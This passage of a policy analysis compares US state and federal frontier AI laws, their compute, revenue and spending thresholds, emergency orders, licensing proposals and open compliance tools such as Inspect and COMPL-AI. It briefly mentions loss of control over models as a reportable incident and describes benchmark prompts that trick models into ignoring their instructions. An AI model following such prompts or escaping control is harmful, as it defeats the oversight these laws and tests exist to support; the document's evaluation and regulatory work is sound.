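| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

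The shared template saves money for a firm that reaches the upper tier, because it can use one safety framework in all three states. It also means the firm crosses all three thresholds at once. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless describes an emerging patchwork of state laws, and differences in deadlines and filings do create some extra work.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates a registration requirement rather than a licence. It bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement contains little more than the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the developer does not need the regulator's approval to operate. A developer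 that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid charges.

Only the upper tier pays for the regulator, so smaller frontier developers in effect get a full fee waiver. The New York law requires large developers to pay "pro rata shares" but does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue. If the regulator cost $8 million a year and eight developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a firm that has just passed $500 million and 0.001 percent for a firm with $100 billion. The smaller firm would pay far less if shares were proportional to revenue. An earlier version of the Illinois bill also divided the cost pro rata without specifying a basis.

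New York's regulator can add reporting requirements by issuing rules, but changing the thresholds there also requires a new law. Regulators in New York and Illinois must include any changes they recommend in their yearly reports, which start in 2028 and 2029 respectively. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

Illinois restored the audit requirement that California had dropped. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire a technically competent auditor each year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main safety and disclosure duties, and the developer publishes the report with sensitive parts removed.

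A firm that newly reaches the upper tier has only 90 days before the audit duty begins, compared with an on-ramp of up to five years under the JOBS Act. Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year, a growing firm usually has some extra warning. A large company from another industry may have less, because it enters the upper tier as soon as it starts its first training run above 10^26 FLOP.

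Audit fees could also rise for firms outside the tier, as they did after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, if few people have the skills to do this work. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois does not license the auditors. This avoids narrowing the supply further, but it also gives the state less control over the quality of their work.

### Compute, training cost or revenue

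The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants legislators to base thresholds on revenue. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) set out its case in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, arguing that thresholds based on a model's technical size go out of date quickly. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for every model with more than 1 billion parameters, and two years later most commercial models were larger than that.

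Appenzeller and Perault object to using training cost as a threshold because nobody can say which costs to include. DeepSeek made one of its models by fine-tuning a version of Llama, Meta's open model, on about a million worked answers from a larger model, a technique called distillation. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000. The research behind the worked answers probably cost millions, and including all the related research at DeepSeek and Meta would bring the total to around $1 billion. Depending on which costs are counted, the model could fall far below SB 1047's $100 million threshold or exceed it about tenfold.

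A law could count only the cost of the final training run, but Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90 percent of development costs come earlier. If the law counted all development costs, a start-up could reach $100 million with a final run that cost $10 million.

Revenue is easier to measure because companies already record it, and a firm with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors. A revenue threshold also fits Appenzeller and Perault's view that laws should regulate how people use AI, not how developers build it, since a product earns revenue only when somebody uses it. They warn that a low threshold, such as the $5 million in a Colorado proposal, would still catch many start-ups. They cite the $100 billion in a Texas proposal as a threshold that would probably separate small firms from large ones. It would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

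Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups and gains if they avoid these duties. In 2024, it and other investors put $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that had said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligent system. Such a firm could train very large models for years without any sales, and a law based on revenue alone would not apply to it in that time. Revenue is a reasonable guide to what an ordinary company can pay, but a laboratory like this could easily afford to comply using its investors' money.

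Two invented firms show how the measures work. The first has sales of $20 million and trains a model like DeepSeek's V3, which was highly capable for its time. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

training compute = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek put the cost of that training at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. The second firm has raised $2 billion but sells nothing, and it spends $150 million on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

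| Test | Cheap, capable model | Rich laboratory without sales |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 FLOP | Exempt | Covered |
| Training cost above $100 million | Exempt | Covered |
| Both together (SB 1047) | Exempt | Covered |
| Revenue above $500 million | Exempt | Exempt |
| Compute, then revenue (the three state laws) | Exempt | Lower tier only |

None of the tests covers the cheap model, and the state laws would exempt it even if Google had trained it, because they require safety frameworks only for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reports the criticism that compute thresholds miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through efficient training. Business groups that sought changes to SB 53 likewise argued that its obligations should depend on the model's risk rather than the developer's size. Their argument is sound on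 safety grounds, but acting on it would mean testing small firms' models, and somebody would have to pay for the tests.

Well-funded laboratories without sales fall outside the upper tier, which is a more avoidable gap. It matters most for models that a firm still uses only internally. Upper-tier developers must report on the risks of such models every few months, but a laboratory without sales does not have to, even though all of its models may be of this kind.

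The gap also continues after sales begin, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If the laboratory releases its first product in February 2027 and earns $2 billion by December, it enters the upper tier on 1 January 2028. By then, the public will have used its model for almost eleven months without the law requiring a safety framework. Silicon Valley Bank's rapid growth exposed the same weakness in rules that assume firms grow slowly. A legislature could reduce the delay by also counting the money a developer has raised from investors or spent on research. It would have to set the threshold for these amounts high, because start-ups need large investments to compete.

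### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that it applies to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also states that no current model has passed 10^26 FLOP. That is almost certainly wrong, because Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3, released in early 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

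The number of firms in the lower tier is harder to establish because developers rarely disclose their training compute and California keeps no register. New York and Illinois will publish lists of developers that file statements, but those lists will include only firms in the upper tier.

The act doesn't require any state agency to measure what compliance costs or whether it discourages entry. The reports due at the start of 2027 cover safety incidents, whistleblowers and the act's definitions. Developers' earlier practices suggest that the act has added little to the largest firms' costs. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic told the legislature that the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. The legislature also found that the major developers had been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, although not all of them reported enough.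 For these firms, the new work is mostly reporting to the state and making sure they follow their own frameworks.

A later entrant whose annual revenue grows past $500 million may have to build the whole system from scratch. If that costs $5 million a year, the entrant spends up to 1 percent of its revenue on duties that cost established rivals almost nothing extra. A rule modelled on what incumbents already do can therefore favour them even if it exempts small firms. The advantage here is modest, because a firm that size can afford the expense and its customers may expect a published framework anyway.

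The law seems unlikely to affect entry by firms below the revenue threshold. Developers that stay under 10^26 FLOP have no duties under the law. The few smaller firms that exceed that limit mainly have to publish a short report, and the technical description they commonly release with a new model is enough if it contains the required facts.

California is also still working out how to apply the law. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the choices the state faces at the start of implementation include which companies the law should cover and how detailed the safety frameworks should be. More detailed frameworks would raise costs only in the upper tier, while a lower revenue threshold would bring in firms that have so far had almost no obligations.

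## Federal proposals in the United States: three tiers or approval before release

Under the three state laws, a laboratory that spends billions of dollars on training but sells nothing stays in the lower tier. The main federal bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would reach such a firm soon after its first sales, because its criteria include spending as well as revenue. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and two newer proposals go further. One of these, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would be a true licensing law. None is law yet, and bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

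### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) covers only developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts them into tiers by revenue and spending on AI development, and a developer must pass both thresholds to move up a tier.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
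| Frontier developer | Any | Any |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The duties are cumulative, so a very large developer must also do everything that the bill demands of the smaller ones.

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, containing much the same facts as California requires. It must tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model. The penalty for violations is up to $1 million a day. California's civil penalty applies only to developers in its upper tier, so the federal bill would be much stricter with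 small developers that conceal an incident.

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. It must send the Commerce Department a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. It must register each year and pay a fee. As in New York, it may not develop or operate a frontier model without registering, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

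A very large frontier developer must also hire an independent verification organisation. The auditor checks each year whether the developer follows its own framework, while the verifier judges whether that framework is good enough. The verifier's test is whether the expected benefits of the developer's models outweigh their catastrophic risks. The verifier reports at least every six months, and the developer has 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommended fixes. Verifiers need a licence from the Commerce Department, but developers do not.

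Both money thresholds apply to totals for the previous 36 months, calculated on the first day of each month. Revenue of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the $500 million threshold in the state laws. The monthly calculation shortens the delay described earlier for a laboratory that releases its first product in February 2027 and earns $2 billion by December. If its sales were even and it had already spent $1 billion on AI, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 March 2027. The state laws would not move it to their upper tier until January 2028.

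The long window keeps some firms in a tier after they shrink. A developer that spends $1.2 billion in one year and almost nothing afterwards would remain above the spending threshold for about two more years.

A developer has 90 days after it first qualifies as large to publish its framework, hire an auditor and register, though these duties don't begin until a year after the act becomes law. If the act were already fully in force, the laboratory in the example would have until 30 May 2027. Because the framework and the auditor are due on the same day, the first auditor may have little compliance to check. Very large developers must also hire a verifier within 90 days, or within a year of the Commerce Department first licensing one with the capacity to take on work, whichever is later.

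Ninety days is a short phase-in period, but a developer can track its 36-month totals as they approach the thresholds. The bill contains no other relief for firms new to a tier, such as a fee waiver or an expiry date for their duties. The registration fee should be small, because it may cover only the cost of running the register, though the bill doesn't specify how developers would share that cost. Developers would also pay their own auditors and verifiers, which is likely to cost far more.

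### Four invented developers

These examples show the effect of requiring both revenue and spending. The last column gives each developer's tier under the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | FRONTIER Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory without sales | 2 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | Frontier developer | Lower tier |
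| Mid-sized developer | 3 × 10^26 | $400 million | $1.8 billion | Large | Lower tier |
| Giant | 10^27 | $300 billion | $60 billion | Very large | Upper tier |
| Start-up fine-tuning another firm's model | 4.2 × 10^20, added to a model that took 3 × 10^26 | $6 million | $15 million | Frontier developer or exempt | Probably exempt |

The laboratory without sales could spend $20 billion and still have only the lightest duties. It would have to report any critical safety incident, even one involving a model it uses only internally. But it would not need a framework, an auditor or regular summaries of risks from internal use. The gap in the state laws therefore remains until the laboratory starts selling, but it then closes much sooner than under those laws.

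The mid-sized developer would gain the most new duties. It has almost none under the state laws, but the federal bill would require a framework, a yearly audit and registration. If these cost $5 million a year, they would equal almost 4 percent of its average annual revenue of $133 million, which is noticeable but small compared with the $600 million a year it spends on AI.

Requiring both conditions also spares large companies for which AI is a small part of the business. A carmaker with $300 billion in sales that trained one frontier model and spent $900 million on AI in three years would stay in the lowest tier. The experts who advised California's governor had worried that thresholds based on company size would cover such firms.

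### Where the text is unclear

Whether the start-up is a frontier developer depends on whose computing power counts. In defining a frontier model, the bill counts the compute used for the original training and for any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It defines a frontier developer as a firm that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model using more than 10^26 operations. On one reading, the firm must have used that much compute itself, and the start-up does not qualify because it has used only about four millionths of that amount. On the other, the start-up qualifies because the total compute used to train its model exceeds the threshold. It would then have to report incidents within 72 hours or risk penalties of up to $1 million a day, which would ruin a firm earning $2 million a year.

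California avoids this problem by counting only a firm's own compute. Copying that rule would protect start-ups but leave a gap. One firm could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and sell it to another, which could add 2 × 10^25. The finished model would exceed the threshold, but neither firm would be a frontier developer. The EU's one-third test would not cover the second firm either, because it added less than a quarter of the original compute. A better rule might exempt small modifications and make a firm count the original compute only if it bought or commissioned the model in order to train it further on a large scale.

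The definition of an affiliate is also flawed because, taken literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that a parent owns directly. The bill describes an affiliate as an entity that, "through an intermediary", controls another, is controlled by another, or is under common control with another. Affiliates' revenue and spending count towards a developer's totals, so a company with $100 billion in sales could put its AI laboratory in a directly owned subsidiary and argue that the parent's revenue doesn't count. California's law covers both direct and indirect control, and the federal drafters probably meant to do the same.

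It is also unclear which costs count as AI development spending. The bill includes money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the firm records it in its accounts. A data centre may train models at night and serve customers by day, and the bill has no rule for dividing its cost. Including security and evaluation creates a perverse incentive, because a developer that has spent $990 million would be classed as large if it spent another $10 million on safety tests. Few firms would skip tests for that reason alone, but the drafters could remove the incentive by excluding safety spending from the total.

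Other faults are harmless. The bill numbers its definitions but several times refers to them by letter. The letters follow the same order as the numbers, with the twelfth letter referring to the twelfth definition, so courts should have no trouble working out what Congress meant.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In June 2025, a year before the FRONTIER Act, the Carnegie Endowment published *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan. The paper argued that rules for frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, and that a spending test could determine which companies are covered. Its example threshold was $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development.

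One of their reasons was that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Developers now get better answers by letting a model reason for longer during use, which adds no compute to the original training run. Another reason was that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves. It may protect its weights badly or give an internal model too much freedom, and a rule that applies only when a model is released would miss both. They also wanted to avoid regulating small firms.

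The FRONTIER Act only partly follows this approach. A developer's spending matters only if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and the bill adds a revenue condition. But its spending threshold of $1 billion over three years is about a third of the annual figure that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. Most of the duties above the lowest tier also concern the company as a whole, including its security and its internal use of models. The sponsors defend the test as protection for entrants, saying in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte) that tying coverage to large AI investments spares smaller firms "unnecessary federal red tape".

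Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a young AI company can afford. A developer that has only just become large might earn $17 million a year and spend $333 million on AI. Compliance costs of $5 million a year would equal 30 percent of its revenue but only 1.5 percent of its AI spending. Judged by revenue alone, the firm would seem unable to pay, but its investors plainly could.

A company-wide total is also easier to calculate than the cost of a single model. Appenzeller and Perault's objection to SB 1047, that nobody can say which earlier research to count, is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which does not divide research costs among models. A developer must still separate AI development from its other business, which is easy for a specialised laboratory and much harder for Google or Microsoft.

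A spending test is weak because it favors efficient developers regardless of how dangerous their models are. At about $80 million per run of 10^26 operations, a firm could train several frontier models in three years for less than $1 billion and never be required to have a safety framework. As training gets cheaper, more firms will be able to do this.

### Thresholds that can only rise

A new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusions. Any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. This procedure would be faster than California's, where the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, and lowering one would take an act of Congress.

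This is hard to reconcile with the bill's instructions. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best captures the developers and models posing catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of better algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. By a review two years later, developers could match a model that now takes 10^26 operations with about 1.1 × 10^25. Even if the Under Secretary found these smaller models just as dangerous, the bill would give no power to cover them.

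Supporters of a one-way rule can argue that it reassures investors in new firms, because a start-up that plans to stay below a threshold knows that no official can lower it halfway through the company's first big project. If the regulator could lower the thresholds, large developers could also lobby it, in the name of safety, to burden smaller competitors with the same duties, whereas under the bill they would have to persuade Congress.

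There is a good case for raising the money thresholds over time. With inflation of 3 percent a year, $1 billion would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years, so the law would gradually reach smaller firms without anyone deciding that it should.

Raising the compute threshold is riskier, because every tier depends on it. If the Under Secretary raised it to 10^27 to spare small firms, a large company whose largest model took 9 × 10^26 operations would also be freed from all its duties. The change might also be permanent, because a power to "increase" a threshold probably does not include the power to lower it. A cautious official who cannot correct a mistake may not raise the threshold, which would leave entrants without the relief the review was supposed to offer.

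The tiers weaken the argument for banning threshold reductions. If the Under Secretary lowered the compute threshold to 3 × 10^25, a start-up above it would have to publish a short report with each model and report serious incidents. It would need a framework and an audit only if it had also spent $1 billion. Entrants could manage these duties if the penalties for small firms were lower. Congress could therefore allow the Under Secretary to raise but not lower the money thresholds, and to change the compute threshold in either direction, with time for Congress to block a reduction, as Parliament and the Council can in the EU.

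### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let developers release models without approval, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover development and internal use as well as release, and it would apply to frontier developers of every size.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and show that the evidence supported the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. The developer could challenge an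 order in court on ordinary grounds only once it was final. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to prison.

These expiry dates help entrants more than a sunset clause on the whole law would, because they put the burden of delay on the government. If the Secretary is slow to justify an emergency order, the order lapses and the model can return to the market, whereas a slow licensing authority keeps the developer's model off it.

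An order could still ruin a firm with only one product, while a giant could keep selling its other models. The mid-sized developer in the table spends $600 million a year on AI, so it would spend about $220 million during a provisional order and one final order, which together last 135 days. But the chance of such an order is probably small for most developers, whereas a licence would delay every new model.

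The Secretary may act too late to prevent harm. If a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and a cyberattack may be over before the Commerce Department hears of it.

An order can also affect firms that did nothing wrong. By default, it covers fine-tuned versions of the suspended model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. A start-up that rents the model through the developer's servers would immediately lose its product. One that runs its own copy of an open model might not be bound, but it could not be confident of that. Small firms that build on a single supplier would share that supplier's regulatory risk, and the bill gives them no right to their own hearing.

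### From a three-year override of state law to none

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of that proposal on 4 June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft's heavier duties applied to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, the same figure as in the state laws. All of these developers would have needed a licensed verifier.

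Compared with the June draft, the July bill reduced the duties of some developers and increased those of others. A developer earning $600 million a year would have needed a verifier under the June draft but not under the July bill, because its three-year revenue of $1.8 billion would leave it well below the top tier. A firm earning $20 million a year would have avoided the heavier duties under the June draft, but under the July bill it could face a framework and a yearly audit if it had spent $1 billion on AI.

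The June draft would also have provided more public money. It authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI could also have charged fees to verifiers and large developers. The draft would have made the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a public supply of data and computing power, permanent by law and opened it to small companies. Access to it would have lowered entrants' development costs, much as CalCompute is supposed to in California.

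The most disputed part of the draft would have overridden state laws aimed specifically at developing AI models, but not state laws on using AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the override could cover all three state frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

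The override would have ended three years after the act became law. States could then have regulated AI development again, and the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois would presumably have come back into force. Unlike most sunset clauses, this one would have added duties, because the federal ones would have continued.

Such an expiry date gives Congress a reason to keep its rules up to date. Leading developers would want to extend the override, and supporters of stricter rules could demand stronger federal standards in return. However, a firm planning a product for the next five years would not know whether it would face one set of rules or several. Legal uncertainty seems to have hurt young firms most after the GDPR, and could do so here.

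The July bill made the override narrower but permanent. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill replaced the blanket rule on model development with one covering three subjects. States could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the three state frontier laws as the bill's targets.

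Replacing three sets of rules with one would have saved the largest firms the most work, because they have the most duties under state law. The mid-sized developer in the table has few state duties, so the bill would have given it more rules to follow overall.

Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

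Without the override, a developer might have to meet federal and state rules that differ in detail. For example, Illinois and the July bill both require a yearly outside audit, but Illinois auditors check compliance with the state law, while federal auditors would check compliance with the developer's framework. If regulators accepted a single report for both purposes, developers would pay for one audit instead of two. This would matter most to firms that have just passed both thresholds.

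The direction of the debate is not settled. A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

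### Informal approval and the MONITOR Act

The federal government has already begun to influence releases without a licensing law. President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity shortly before the June draft appeared. Hashim and colleagues write that legally requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

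Informal approval is hard for entrants to navigate even if officials treat everyone fairly. A newcomer cannot look up in a statute which models need approval, how long a decision should take or where to appeal, while a leading developer that talks to the White House every week can ask officials directly.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have restricted this kind of control by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could have sued over any other restriction imposed for that reason. An agency might still have gotten around the clause by giving a different reason, such as protecting ordinary trade secrets or controlling exports.

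Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, takes the opposite approach and would make approval a legal requirement. According to the announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill is meant to oversee the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which developers of advanced models need approval before release and independent organisations verify the models.

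In September, Schiff had called for legislation to make independent monitors inside AI companies "a requirement of all companies". *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) based the case on Congress's failure to regulate social media in time. Applied literally, such a rule would make even a ten-person start-up pay for a monitor. Limiting approval to the most advanced models removes most of that problem, but not for firms that are close to catching up with the leaders.

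For those firms, the time a licence takes would matter far more than the fee. The mid-sized developer spends about $50 million a month on AI. If approval took three months, it would spend $150 million while it waited, or 30 times the $5 million a year that the FRONTIER Act's duties might cost. Waiving a $500,000 application fee in full would hardly change that total. A model that stayed competitive for nine months would also lose a third of its sales to the wait.

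A deadline for decisions would therefore protect entrants better than a fee waiver, but Congress would have to decide what happens if the authority misses the deadline. Automatic approval would protect firms from delay but could let a dangerous model through. Automatic refusal would avoid that risk but leave firms exposed to delay. The FDA's history suggests that even a deadline with neither consequence can lead to rushed decisions.

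A shortage of verifiers could lengthen the wait. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers need not hire a verifier until a year after the Commerce Department has licensed one with spare capacity, so an initial shortage would delay only that requirement. In a licensing scheme, a shortage delays the product. Large developers could book the best verifiers a year ahead, as they can with computing power, and leave newcomers at the back of the queue. To guard against a shortage, the July bill shielded licensed verifiers from most lawsuits. It also required Congress's audit office, GAO, to report every year on barriers to entry in the verifier market, but required no such report for AI developers.

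### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November. The bill would include safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, and would leave states free to adopt stronger rules, according to Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy is a Republican, so the bill is the only one of the three current proposals with support from both parties. The sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text.

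According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

If a developer may go ahead unless the Secretary objects, the draft is not, strictly speaking, a licensing law. The difference could be slight for an entrant, who still has to wait for the government's test if a model must pass one before release.

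Government testers could nevertheless help small firms. Testing is a fixed compliance cost, and if taxpayers covered it, a newcomer would not have to pay for it or compete for a private verifier. If developers had to pay for the evaluators in their own offices, the cost would burden the smallest covered firm most. The government could also staff only a limited number of companies. CAISI would have to recruit people whom AI companies pay very well, and it would probably send them to the largest developers first. If other firms had to wait for evaluators before releasing anything, the shortage of staff would become a barrier to entry.

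The draft's liability rule, which would make developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against other people, could also affect firms unequally. A large firm can pay claims out of profits or insure itself cheaply. A small firm may need insurance before customers or investors will deal with it, and insurers have little evidence for pricing the risk of an unfamiliar model.

The measure that would affect competition most may be one aimed at the speed of AI progress. CAISI could require developers to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

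If every developer faced the same limit on how fast it could increase its training compute, followers could never catch up with a leader that grew as fast as the rules allowed. If each could at most triple its compute every year, a leader at 10^27 operations and a follower at 10^26 would reach 9 × 10^27 and 9 × 10^26 after two years, and the leader would still have ten times as much. Under a common ceiling of 10^27, the leader would have to stop while the follower caught up, which would take a little over two years at the same tripling rate. A ceiling would slow the most advanced work just as well, without protecting the firm that was ahead when the rule began. CAISI could also apply the growth limit only to developers near the frontier, as long as followers had to meet the same safety standards on reaching it.

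## Free public software for testing and compliance

Each of the federal proposals would require the developers it covers to produce evidence about the dangers of their models. Much of that work is the same for every firm, so open compliance tools could lower a newcomer's costs without exempting its models from the safety standard.

### What a developer has to produce

The EU's code of practice shows how much evidence a frontier developer may need. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a developer that follows the code sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and the measures taken against them, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. Outside evaluators must normally also test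 the model.

| Evidence | What shared software can supply | What the developer must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Ready-made tests and a program to run and score them | Choose suitable tests, pay for computing, interpret the results |
| Documentation | Forms and guidance | Supply accurate facts |
| Incident procedures | Templates for plans and reports | Watch for incidents and respond in time |
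| Audit evidence | Automatic records of every test | Hire an auditor and give it access |

### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, released Inspect as free software in May 2024 and still maintains it. Inspect handles the mechanics of testing, and its documentation describes three parts to each test. The dataset contains the questions, with a correct answer or grading instructions for each. The solver sets how the model approaches a question, such as answering once, checking its own work, or using tools over many steps. The scorer grades the result by comparing text or having another model judge it. Inspect also saves a log so someone else can check each answer.

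Suppose a developer wants to know how often its model refuses to help with cyberattacks. The developer puts 200 harmful requests in the dataset, has the solver send each one unchanged, and has a second model mark every reply as help or refusal. If the developer's model refuses 190 of them, it scores 95 percent. To run the same test on a competitor's model, the developer only has to change the model's name in the command.

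More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made tests, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, runs its tests on Inspect, and other governments also use it. Apollo Research, another evaluator, dropped its own software after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that would have taken months to build.

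The institute has no power to license models, and no regulator accepts an Inspect score as proof of compliance. A log can show that a developer ran a test properly, but somebody still has to decide whether it was the right test.

### COMPL-AI

COMPL-AI is an attempt to work out which tests the EU's AI Act calls for. The Swiss university ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI maintain it, mainly for developers who want to check their own models. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) describe how they collected the Act's requirements, translated them into measurable properties, and chose benchmarks (standard tests) for each one.

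For example, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs. The team took this to include prompts that trick a model into ignoring its instructions, and chose two collections of such prompts as tests. Article 50 requires that people know when they are dealing with AI. To test this, the team wrote 74 scenarios, some deliberately misleading, in which the model should deny being human. The model's score is the share of scenarios in which it does so.

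COMPL-AI's developers found no adequate way to measure whether a language model can explain its answers, or how easily people can correct its mistakes, so the software does not test these requirements. Among the 12 models they tested, smaller ones generally scored poorly on robustness and safety. A newcomer that can afford only a small model may therefore have more to fix.

*COMPL-AI*, from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, lists 27 benchmarks. The current version runs on Inspect, and a single command starts all the tests. Nine of the benchmarks measure general ability, such as mathematics and coding, and two measure resistance to attack. None measures whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, which is what a licensing authority would most want to know. The maintainers are adding coverage of the code of practice's safety and security chapter, which deals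 with such risks.

LatticeFlow AI, which sells compliance services, advertises in *Turn Regulations into Evidence-Based Compliance* that the EU AI Office "welcomed" COMPL-AI. This does not mean that the office officially accepted it. Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no legal force.

### AI Verify and Project Moonshot

Singapore's tools are mainly for companies that use AI in their products, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), maintains them. Companies use AI Verify, first released in 2022, to assess their systems against 11 principles of AI governance. IMDA and the American standards agency NIST have mapped their frameworks onto each other, so a firm operating in both countries can reuse some of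 its work.

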